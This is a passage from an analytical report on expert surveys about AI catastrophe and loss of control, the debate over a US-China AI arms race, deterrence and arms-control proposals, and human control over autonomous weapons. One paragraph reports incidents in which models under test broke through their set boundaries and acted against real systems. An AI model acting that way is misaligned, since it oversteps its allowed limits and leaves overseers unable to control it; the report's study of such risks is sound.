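Forecasts of human-level AI differ between two surveys that asked different people different questions. In the Atlantic Council's survey, 58 percent of respondents expected AI to match or exceed human abilities at any task by 2036. In IST's, 80 percent gave a best guess of 2035 or earlier for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The Atlantic Council asked whether it would happen within the decade, while IST asked for a year. IST's respondents may be more convinced that such AI is near, but the different questions could also explain the gap.

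Year-to-year changes in a single survey can also mislead. The Atlantic Council reports that the gap between optimists and pessimists about AI's effect on global affairs is closing. Optimists fell from 58 to 56 percent in a year, and pessimists rose from 29 to 32 percent. With a few hundred respondents, chance can easily produce changes of that size, and the Council may have reached different people each year.

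### Catastrophe and loss of control in the IST survey

IST found that 61 percent of the experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, as IST defines it, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose from ranges such as "1 percent to under 5 percent", and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's two choices.

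Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Many of the others would not name a limit, and 24 percent of those who answered the question about limits said they were too uncertain to name one. Of the 56, 25 people (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16 percent) put it in the same range and 22 (39 percent) put it lower. The 61 percent combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took part. If the other 55 had answered, the share could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent. The 56 were not a random sample, but even in one that size, chance could shift the result by about 13 points in either direction.

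The nine people who chose the same range for both questions are hard to classify. Someone who picked "1 percent to under 5 percent" both times may think the risk is 1 percent and be willing to accept 4 percent.

The IST report describes this result inconsistently. Only 25 of the 56 respondents, less than half, put the risk above their limit, and the question was about the period up to 2050. The executive summary correctly describes them as a majority of those who answered both questions, but the foreword calls them a majority of respondents. The discussion of key findings states that most experts believe the risk right now exceeds their limit, and a chart heading in the appendix also says that most experts put the risk above their limit.

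The 61 percent figure reflects low limits as much as high estimates. About 26 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, but most gave a lower figure, typically between 1 and 5 percent. For 35 percent of respondents, the limit for acceptable risk was below 1 percent. Someone who sees a 2 percent risk and would accept half a percent counts towards the 61 percent, even though they think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Their position is reasonable, since a 2 percent chance of 10 million deaths amounts to 200,000 expected deaths.

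The survey's median estimate for losing control of AI hides a split among respondents. Asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years, the median respondent said 33 percent, but about a quarter said 15 percent or less and another quarter said 75 percent or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the answers clustered towards both ends. A minister who heard only the median might prepare for a moderate risk, although many respondents think the event is either unlikely or more likely than not.

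Respondents came much closer to agreement on the weaker claim that the probability is at least 10 percent, which 87 percent accepted. They were divided again on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 5 percent very confident, 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical.

"Outside human control" could describe a program that slips out of a test environment for an afternoon or one that nobody can ever shut down. IST collected its last answers on 15 July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the first of several incidents, at more than one organisation, in which models under test broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. By the looser meaning, these models had already been outside human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the incidents alongside their results, but the respondents could not have taken the disclosures into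 account.

Two other statements in the report about losing control sound broader than the evidence behind them. The discussion of key findings says that 48 percent of respondents thought regaining control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits "depends entirely on implementation". That question appeared only in the optional cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, so the figure represents about 20 people. The discussion also says respondents were clear that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign. This claim is based on optional written comments, and the detailed findings attribute the concern about loss of control to "a smaller but insistent group".

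The report is also inconsistent about how many respondents trust testing to reduce catastrophic risks. The summary at the start of its policy chapter gives 79 percent, and the detailed finding a few pages later gives 74 percent. The figures for technical safeguards also differ, at 74 and 69 percent. The most likely explanation is that the higher figures leave out people who answered "unsure", but the report does not state this. Both testing figures are clear majorities, but neither meets the nine-in-ten standard for consensus.

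## Whether there is an AI arms race and what to do about it

The term "arms race" fits only if the rivals are states or armed groups that might fight each other, are adding to their military power as well as their wealth, and are reacting to each other. The last condition is the hardest to prove. An army might have bought new software whatever the enemy did, because a general wanted it, a company lobbied for it or civilian firms had made it cheap.

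Politicians and journalists also use "AI race" for other kinds of competition. Companies such as OpenAI and Google compete for customers, staff and investors, and would continue to even if the US and China settled their differences. Countries compete to put existing AI systems to use in factories, ministries and armies. And some companies, perhaps with governments behind them, want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). These contests overlap, because a model that a company builds for office workers can end up inside a military system, as Claude did in Maven. But they call for different remedies, since an arms-control treaty would not stop two chatbot makers from cutting corners.

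The race to AGI is the vaguest of them. When RAND and Perry World House commissioned papers on it, they let the contributors define "AGI" and "race" for themselves. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* reports that several described a contest to reach some unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible. Participants at Perry World House's October 2025 conference complained that this race had no clear timeline, no agreed measure of progress and no account of what winning would mean, Henry and Shattuck report.

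By the strict definition, the clearest AI arms race is between Russia and Ukraine. Each army's jamming gives the other a reason to build drones that can find their targets without a radio link, and each new drone gives the enemy a reason to look for another defence. Other countries may be contributing to this race. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, which described a proposal for Russia to trade combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI technology. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian drone in use has already benefited. It is harder to say whether the United States and China are in an arms race, and most of the expert debate is about them.

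### An arms race or an adoption contest

Paul Scharre rejects the label "arms race" because AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He told Rodriguez in October 2025 that the two countries are competing to adopt AI. He thinks that getting a technology first, or having the best version of it, matters less in war than working out how to use it. Armies had to learn what tanks were for, for example, and cavalry officers were unenthusiastic about them. One practitioner in IST's survey similarly predicted that the military that learns fastest will win even if its AI is slightly worse.

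If Scharre is right, the United States may be ahead in the less important part of the competition. Participants at the Perry World House conference thought it led in building frontier models but lagged in using them, while China had higher public trust in AI and a government that pushes ministries and industry to adopt it. They added that armies change slowly, so the advantage would go to whoever could test AI systems, fit them into training and logistics, and keep them working.

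The 1 percent figure cannot settle whether there is an arms race, however. An arms race depends on how fast spending changes and why, so a small share that doubled every year in response to China would still count. The defence budget also leaves out most of the money going into AI. Henry and Shattuck describe private labs, chipmakers and utilities investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and power supplies, and the Pentagon can buy the results. Scharre could reply that these companies are seeking customers and would build the data centres even if China posed no military threat.

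Scharre also gave his figure before important changes in American policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.) In June a presidential directive told the Pentagon to speed up the delivery of frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts. Officials who write such documents evidently believe they are in a race, regardless of what their budgets show, and Scharre has warned about that belief. "Adoption contest" is still the better description of what the two armies are doing. That may change if they begin to match each other's reaction times, which is the race in speed Scharre fears.

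### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants one. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another, and the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis, whose work shaped some of IST's questions, argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

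AI makes that distinction difficult to draw, because a program that spots an approaching tank column can also pick targets for an invasion. Military AI is also hard to measure. Scharre points out that a government can count a rival's aircraft, see that the rival has three times as many and decide not to fight, but it cannot compare two swarming algorithms without a war. A government that cannot measure its rival's strength may assume the worst and build more, or it may overrate its own software and take risks. Scharre also sees an opposite effect, because AI makes preparations for a surprise attack harder to hide.

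In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a simple game. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI and receives the leader's gain. The other receives the follower's gain, which comes from using the technology later.

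To illustrate such a game with invented numbers, suppose the leader gains 10 points and the follower 4. If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of leading and can expect 7 points on average. A country that races against a cautious rival is sure to lead. But racing also produces a more dangerous AGI, so each country loses 2 points, whoever built it.

| | China is cautious | China races |
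|---|---|---|
| **The US is cautious** | 7 each | US 2, China 8 |
| **The US races** | US 8, China 2 | 5 each |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (8 instead of 7) or races (5 instead of 2). The same is true for China, so both race and get 5, although both could have had 7 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

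Now suppose the danger takes away 5 points instead of 2. Racing against a cautious rival brings only 5, less than the 7 from shared caution, so neither country wants to race first. But a country that expects its rival to race will still race, because it would get 2 by racing and lose 1 by holding back. Shared caution and a race are now both stable. The outcome depends on what each country expects of the other, so fear alone can cause a race and reassurance can prevent one.

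The game changes from one type to the other when the danger subtracts 3 points, which is half the gap between the leader's gain and the follower's. If the leader's gain is A, the follower's is B and the shared danger is C, racing against a cautious rival yields A − C and shared caution yields (A + B)/2, so racing is tempting as long as C is less than (A − B)/2. Experts who think the leader's prize is huge and the danger small will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think any lead will be brief, or the danger grave, will see a game in which reassurance can work. Much of the disagreement over an AGI race is about how large the leader's advantage and the danger are.

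The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it added more than 3 points, a country would do best to stay cautious even when its rival was racing, so the two would not both race. That would be the case if two hurried projects were much more likely to go wrong than one.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their more general model. When countries think that being first outweighs the danger, they tend to accelerate. When they think the danger is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both governments have the same information, see the risks the same way, and can steer their companies. Real governments don't fully meet any of these assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse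 and the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

None of these models can show how large the danger or the prize is. Open Philanthropy, which considers advanced AI potentially very dangerous, was among the donors who made or recommended gifts for RAND's work on AGI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

### The argument for racing

The case for racing rests on three claims: that the rival will build powerful AI whatever we do, that whoever leads will gain a lasting advantage, and that nobody could verify a promise to hold back.

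There is good evidence that Chinese companies can build what American ones build. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that China's frontier models were narrowing the performance gap. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, puts that gap at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. It is less clear whether China's government is trying to reach AGI first. Participants at Perry World House thought that American firms were captivated by AGI while China was prioritizing the use of existing models. China might also speed up because the United States does, in which case the American response to a perceived race would help cause one.

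The narrowing gap casts doubt on the claim that the leader gains a lasting advantage. If a follower can nearly catch up in three years, being first may bring little benefit. In a paper in the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons in one attack that it could never rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or change how it delivers its weapons. So even if AGI made a country far richer and its conventional forces far stronger, it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

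Fearon's argument implies limits on what the leading country could do with its advantage, but it does not show that the advantage would be small. Abraham and colleagues list possible rewards that do not require a war, including influence over technical standards, access to new markets and diplomatic leverage. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, adds that beliefs can matter as much as facts, since leaders who wrongly thought a rival was about to gain the power to disarm them might attack to prevent it. A race could therefore be dangerous even if Fearon is right about the technology, because a government might not accept his reasoning.

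Experts have not settled how much there is to gain from winning an AI race. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 300 publications and found disagreement about how soon AGI might come and how far it would change the balance of power. The core review covered only works in English, so it provides little evidence of how much Chinese scholars think there is to gain.

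Critics of racing concede that agreements to limit military AI would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, place AI in a "dead zone" for traditional treaties. Because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, an inspector who saw enough to check a promise would also see military and commercial secrets. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers cannot yet understand a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

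Some forms of restraint may still be possible to check. Fujimoto and Benz emphasise that AI is digital and advances in small laboratories, but the largest models also need data centres and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. Outsiders could therefore learn something about the size of a rival's effort, though much less about its purpose. Governments also have selfish reasons for some kinds of restraint, since an army that holds back an unreliable weapon protects its own soldiers whether or not the enemy does the same.

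Another assumption, often unstated, is that the benefits of haste outweigh the harms. The collection contains opposing views on this. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes that competition is already leading companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would also make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and that AGI itself might help governments predict one another's behaviour.

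Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors have strong reasons to be secretive. The collection's editors similarly write that the dispute depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. Brundage's view requires fewer favourable conditions, but it gives little guidance to a government that slows down while its rival does not.

### What the surveys found

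The survey evidence on an arms race comes mostly from people other than the independent specialists. IST asked its 111 practitioners how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China. A bare majority (54 percent) expected it to raise the risk, 7 percent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 percent were unsure. The remaining 12 percent chose "Other", generally to say that the effect would depend on how countries used AI and which of them had the advantage. These answers add up to 100 percent, so either the question had no option for saying that AI would make no difference or nobody chose it.

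A higher risk of escalation does not necessarily mean war. When IST asked how AI would change conflict, the largest group of respondents, 32 percent, was unsure. Another 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change.

Support for arms control was wider. Of the practitioners, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who answered "Other" gave conditional support. Some doubted that negotiators could design or enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first. Only 44 percent of the same practitioners rated international coordination as effective for preventing an AI catastrophe, the lowest figure for any measure on the list. Some of them apparently support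 pursuing agreements even though they do not expect international coordination to work very well.

On the choice between speed and safety, 38 percent favoured a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent did the same for speed. The report's foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution. The gap between the two sides is only about three people, so the better evidence for a tilt is that 12 percent strongly prioritised safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed. IST also asked a question more directly relevant to a race to AGI, which was what kind of AI the country should develop first. Only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although most of these practitioners expect AGI by the mid-2030s.

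Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about a broader danger, which the researchers call competitive dynamics. On average, the experts put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6 percent, but they disagreed sharply, as they did in their other estimates of catastrophe. The definition covers companies that rush out products as well as states that rush weapons into service, so the figure does not measure how much the experts feared an arms race between armies.

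CFR asked its foreign-policy experts what would most likely have driven a binding international framework for AI if one emerged by 2035. Brandt and Segal report that the most common answer was an agreement between the United States and China, but give no percentage. Everyone had to answer, including those who thought no framework would ever emerge, so the result shows only which route respondents thought most likely if one did. In their shorter summary, Brandt and Segal call such a deal "a dim prospect" given current relations and add that it would leave out most of the world.

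The study that came closest to asking independent specialists, *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), is also the oldest. In autumn 2021, before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers in Hamburg surveyed 30 experts who worked on new technologies and security. The experts rated twelve military technologies, four of them uses of AI, from 0 to 5 on how far each might strengthen or weaken "arms race stability", meaning the absence of incentives for a state to enlarge or improve its nuclear forces.

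On balance, the experts expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to weaken this stability, and AI for command, intelligence and surveillance to strengthen it. Clearer information may reassure a government that its rival is not preparing an attack. The experts could skip technologies they did not feel able to judge, so some of these results may come from fewer than 30 people. The definition of stability also limits the results, because a rush to buy conventional drones would not count unless it gave someone a reason to build more or better nuclear weapons.

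Favaro and colleagues described an ongoing arms race in new military technology. They based this partly on the experts' forecast that the United States, Russia and China would all be able to deploy all twelve technologies by 2040. But the forecast alone does not show that the three countries are reacting to one another, because armies that draw on the same civilian science can reach the same point at about the same time. The experts also named competition between great powers as the main driver of future research. This is better evidence of a race, though it is still an opinion about motives.

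### Primacy

Specialists who agree that a race is dangerous can disagree about the remedy. Supporters of primacy want the United States to get ahead and stay there, mainly by building more computing capacity and denying advanced chips to China. Official policy has leaned this way. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, and successive administrations have used export controls and investment limits. In written answers to IST, a vocal minority of practitioners also saw American primacy as the real opportunity.

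Participants at Perry World House thought the American lead in computing was real but insufficient. Export controls can slow a rival's access to chips, but the United States still depends on a narrow supply chain to make and package them, and on electricity that data centres may not be able to get. A more serious objection is that primacy is most dangerous when it seems about to succeed. Brundage warns that a state which believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first. Supporters of primacy can answer that falling behind is dangerous too, but that argument is strongest if the lead would be large and lasting, which Fearon and the narrowing gap put in doubt.

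### Deterrence and sabotage

Deterrence works by convincing a rival that an attack, or a bid for dominance, would fail or do it more harm than good. The best-known proposal for applying deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who runs an AI-safety organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sold training data to AI companies. Only Hendrycks came mainly from outside the industry. As Fujimoto and Benz describe MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each government would expect this, so none would try. The name and reasoning copy mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

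The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. Everyone would notice a large missile attack, but Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can remain covert. A state that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation, and a victim might blame the wrong country. Governments would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and specialists cannot agree on what an AGI race is. A nervous government might therefore attack a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model.

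Nuclear deterrence also depended on each side remaining vulnerable, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that could have upset this. Under MAIM, AI projects would likewise have to stay exposed to sabotage. But any government that feared an attack would harden its facilities, hide them and build in spare capacity, which is the first of three ways Mueller lists to avert an attack. The other two are to threaten retaliation and to reward restraint, for instance by sharing technology.

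Supporters of MAIM can reply that states can already sabotage one another's AI projects, so it is better to plan for this than to ignore it. The participants at Perry World House partly agreed. They thought pre-emptive strikes on data centres developing AGI were unlikely, but saw cyberattacks and other covert harm to AI infrastructure as a real risk. Henry and Shattuck report this as general agreement but give no numbers.

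Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a less aggressive approach. The United States would make its AI systems more resilient, prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it. This plan does not depend on correctly predicting when AGI will arrive or what it will do. But because it would not slow anyone down, it would leave the danger from hasty development largely in place.

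### Negotiated limits

Vaynman and Volpe proposed an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would agree that military systems must carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety rules, so that outsiders could recognise them. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as higher prices from governments, access to profitable markets and state help with the cost of compliance.

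The proposal addresses Jervis's problem, because a state that can tell its rival's military AI from its civilian AI has less reason to fear all of it. But an army could cheat by leaving the watermark off, and inspectors would have to find the unmarked system among thousands of civilian ones. Countries outside the cartel would also have to follow rules written by stronger countries. In CFR's survey, 43 percent of respondents thought that even a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capability in fewer hands, perhaps because they were thinking of the nuclear agreements that limited who could have the bomb.

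Timing is another difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear technology changed over decades, while AI can change substantially during a single negotiation. They concede that the moment for AI arms control may not have come. The nuclear treaties have also become a less encouraging example since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Favaro and colleagues see some hope, because rivals may find limits more attractive once the weaker side begins to catch up. If so, the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models could help negotiators.

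### Confidence-building

Confidence-building measures aim to reduce suspicion without limiting what anyone may build. States tell one another what they are doing, warn of tests or agree on how to handle an accident. Horowitz has argued for this approach to military AI since at least 2020, and the Perry World House conference preferred it to a general treaty. Henry and Shattuck list some candidates:

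- keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions;
- promising not to attack AI infrastructure in peacetime;
- agreeing on a common way to classify and report accidents;
- setting up hotlines for use when a system fails.

These measures require little, which makes them easier to accept but also easier to abandon. A promise not to attack data centres in peacetime, for example, requires no sacrifice until a crisis begins. When IST asked practitioners to rate several diplomatic risks, the absence of international norms for military AI worried them most, and more than a third called it extremely concerning.

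The specialists have not agreed on whether to combine talks on military and civilian AI. Henry and Shattuck write that separate talks would be counterproductive because the same companies and models serve both. In a small poll before the conference, participants split evenly on the question. Combined talks would include the companies that build the models, but separate talks would let civilian safety work continue when military relations were bad.

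The value of these measures also depends on the two countries' incentives. If each would rather be cautious as long as the other is, a hotline and an exchange of accident reports could be enough to stop a race that neither wants. But if each would gain by racing against a cautious rival, better information will not help, and only enforceable limits or a change in what the leading country stands to win would alter the result.

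## Autonomous weapons and human control over force

Almost every government, army and campaign group in the debate on autonomous weapons agrees that humans must keep control over the use of force. They agree so readily partly because they mean different things by control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares some official wordings. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. The British defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in a wider policy. NATO members have promised appropriate levels of judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. These wordings leave it unclear whether a drone operator must approve each strike.

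Scholars have tried to define meaningful control more exactly. According to a summary by Jungherr and colleagues, it means that a person understands what the system is doing, monitors it in real time, can intervene when something goes wrong and is accountable for the outcome.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

An army can keep a person in charge of a weapon in three main ways. The weapon can wait until someone approves each strike, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". It can act while a supervisor watches and can stop it, with the human "on the loop". Or a commander can set limits beforehand on the type of target, the area and the time, and leave the weapon to work within them. Two situations from recent wars show that approving each strike does not always give the most control, and that setting limits beforehand does not always give the least.

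If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, a drone that needs human approval for each strike and hasn't received it must turn back, land or crash. A drone whose pilot approved the target seconds earlier can fly on, but nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target or the crew climbs out with raised hands. If a human supervisor only has a veto, the army has to choose whether the drone stops or continues its attack when it loses the link. Stopping would let the enemy defeat every drone with a jammer, which is the problem that AI guidance was meant to solve, while continuing would mean the supervisor can veto a strike only when the enemy isn't jamming the link.

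Limits set beforehand still work, because the drone stores them on board. A drone that may attack only tanks, inside one two-kilometre square, for the next ten minutes remains under some control even when nobody can reach it. How much control depends on how well the drone recognises tanks and whether there are civilian vehicles in the square.

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed degraded communications among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. It also barred uncrewed systems that normally attack only operator-selected targets from selecting new ones when they lose contact. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-approved and AI-run modes during a mission, so a human may be "in the loop" at launch but not ten minutes later.

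In the other situation, officers approve each target on a list in seconds. A human approves every strike, so the army meets the standard that sounds strictest. Israeli officers told Abraham that they spent 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, one officer could review Lavender's 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers also said the program was wrong one time in ten, which would mean about 3,700 of the names were mistakes. A quick check that the target was male would catch few of them. The Israeli army disputes this account of its procedures.

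A veto over the same list would be no better unless the supervisor had more time to use it. Limits set beforehand might do more, because officers can think about them before they are under pressure. Officers could forbid strikes on family homes, require a minimum of evidence for each name or cap the number of targets one person may review in an hour. But they could also set the limits so loosely that almost any strike would be allowed. Whether a human is really in control seems to depend more on having the time, information and authority to say no than on the type of control.

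### Experiments on over-trust

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and they sometimes followed its advice when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it. This is one of the experiments behind Jungherr and colleagues' warning about supervising machines.

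In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on national-security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could lead them to over-trust it.

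Neither experiment involved officers choosing targets in a war. Officers have training and legal duties that volunteers lack, but they have less time and face an enemy trying to fool the software. An army could measure the problem directly by slipping known errors into a target list and counting how many its officers catch.

### Bans, rules and existing law

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its academic allies include the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Some supporters of a ban believe a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Others object that machines cannot reliably tell whom they may lawfully attack. Better technology could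 persuade the second group, but not the first, to accept such weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restricting the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is close to what the campaigners want. Both differ more from specialists who want new rules but not necessarily a ban on targeting people.

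Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom teaches at the US Army War College, would give extra scrutiny to any system that helps decide on the use of lethal force, with or without human oversight, if it depends on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain. They consider labels such as "fully autonomous" too vague to base regulation on. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, which would exclude most weapons now in use.

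Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, make a more philosophical case for limits. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that people agree more easily on evils to avoid than on goods to pursue. Fear of nuclear war helped build support for arms control, and they think fear of uncontrollable weapons could do the same. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries about six military uses of AI, gives a reason for doubt. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more, perhaps because they feared that rivals would use it.

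Those who think no new treaty is necessary point to the laws of war, which already forbid attacks on civilians and disproportionate harm, and require armies to take precautions. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself, though a particular weapon or use may be. Governments can review new weapons before they field them, and courts can try commanders who misuse them. Russia has long defended existing law in the UN talks. Among the strategists, Horowitz is closest to this view, since he wants policy to keep humans responsible and thinks the term "autonomous weapon" is too broad for a sensible ban, though he favours confidence-building measures between states.

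This position depends on armies testing their weapons properly, and recent American evidence is not reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts.

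Ten projects cannot represent three hundred, and some were at an early stage. A team that has found risks may also be doing its job well. The missing staff and the uncertainty about monitoring are harder to excuse. The audit is evidence that current testing is inadequate, though better-funded testing might be enough.

### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the accountability argument in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. The programmer did not intend it, the commander could not have foreseen it, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths.

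The best reply to Sparrow is that the commander takes responsibility by releasing the weapon, as an artillery officer answers for shells she cannot steer after firing. This works when she can roughly foresee what the weapon will do, but works badly when the weapon surprises its own makers, so the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable weapons would address much of Sparrow's worry. Rebecca Crootof's proposed "war torts", which do not depend on fault, would cover some of the remaining cases.

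Defenders of autonomous weapons can also point out that human decisions do not guarantee accountability. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and by September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. This weakens the claim that autonomy creates the accountability problem, but it is hardly a reason to automate more of the process.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

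A tank is recognisable by its shape, but whether a person is a lawful target can depend on what that person is doing. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC adds in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon are unlikely to know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A user who does not know the target cannot judge whether the attack is lawful.

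Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has done research for the US Army, gives the strongest reply. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot feels none of these and does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it might one day follow the laws of war better than people do. Arkin is talking about future machines, while his opponents are often talking about existing ones.

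There is little evidence on existing machines, but most of it is unfavourable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A system trained on many landscapes may still fail in the tropics if engineers have tested it only in Europe, because they tend to tune it to the places where they test it. Such failures are hard to predict from the outside.

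Testing Arkin's claim would require comparing machines and soldiers on the same targets in realistic conditions, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Average error rates would not settle the matter either, because a thousand drones with the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers usually make different ones.

Experts disagree much less about weapons that attack objects in places with few civilians. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, for example, hardly has to tell soldiers from civilians.

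### Too fast for people

That ship's gun is also the best example of the argument from speed, since a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late. Military planners now extend the argument to attacks. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised text describes humans initiating actions today, and AI initiating them in future systems while humans monitor. Humans could then veto an action but would no longer approve it first, and a veto is the form of control most vulnerable to jamming and inattention. The text adds that the pace of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

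A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This may be consistent with the doctrine, since that passage describes the future and the doctrine concedes that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. But the doctrine does not include the guidelines it calls for.

Opponents answer that most attacks are less urgent than missile defence. A building on a target list will usually still be there in an hour, so if a commander doesn't have ten minutes to check it, the commander's own schedule is the reason. If Paul Scharre is right about a race in speed, autonomous weapons also create part of the need for speed that they are meant to meet.

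Ukraine is a useful test of whether armies can keep people in control of drones, because jamming gives both sides strong reasons to remove the human operator. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission still involves a pilot for each drone, an operator watching sensors and electronic warfare, and an engineer. Both armies can evidently fight the largest drone war so far with people at the controls. It is less clear whether they would still do so if the software were better, and CSIS expects software eventually to direct hundreds or thousands of machines at once.

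### Cheap weapons in more hands

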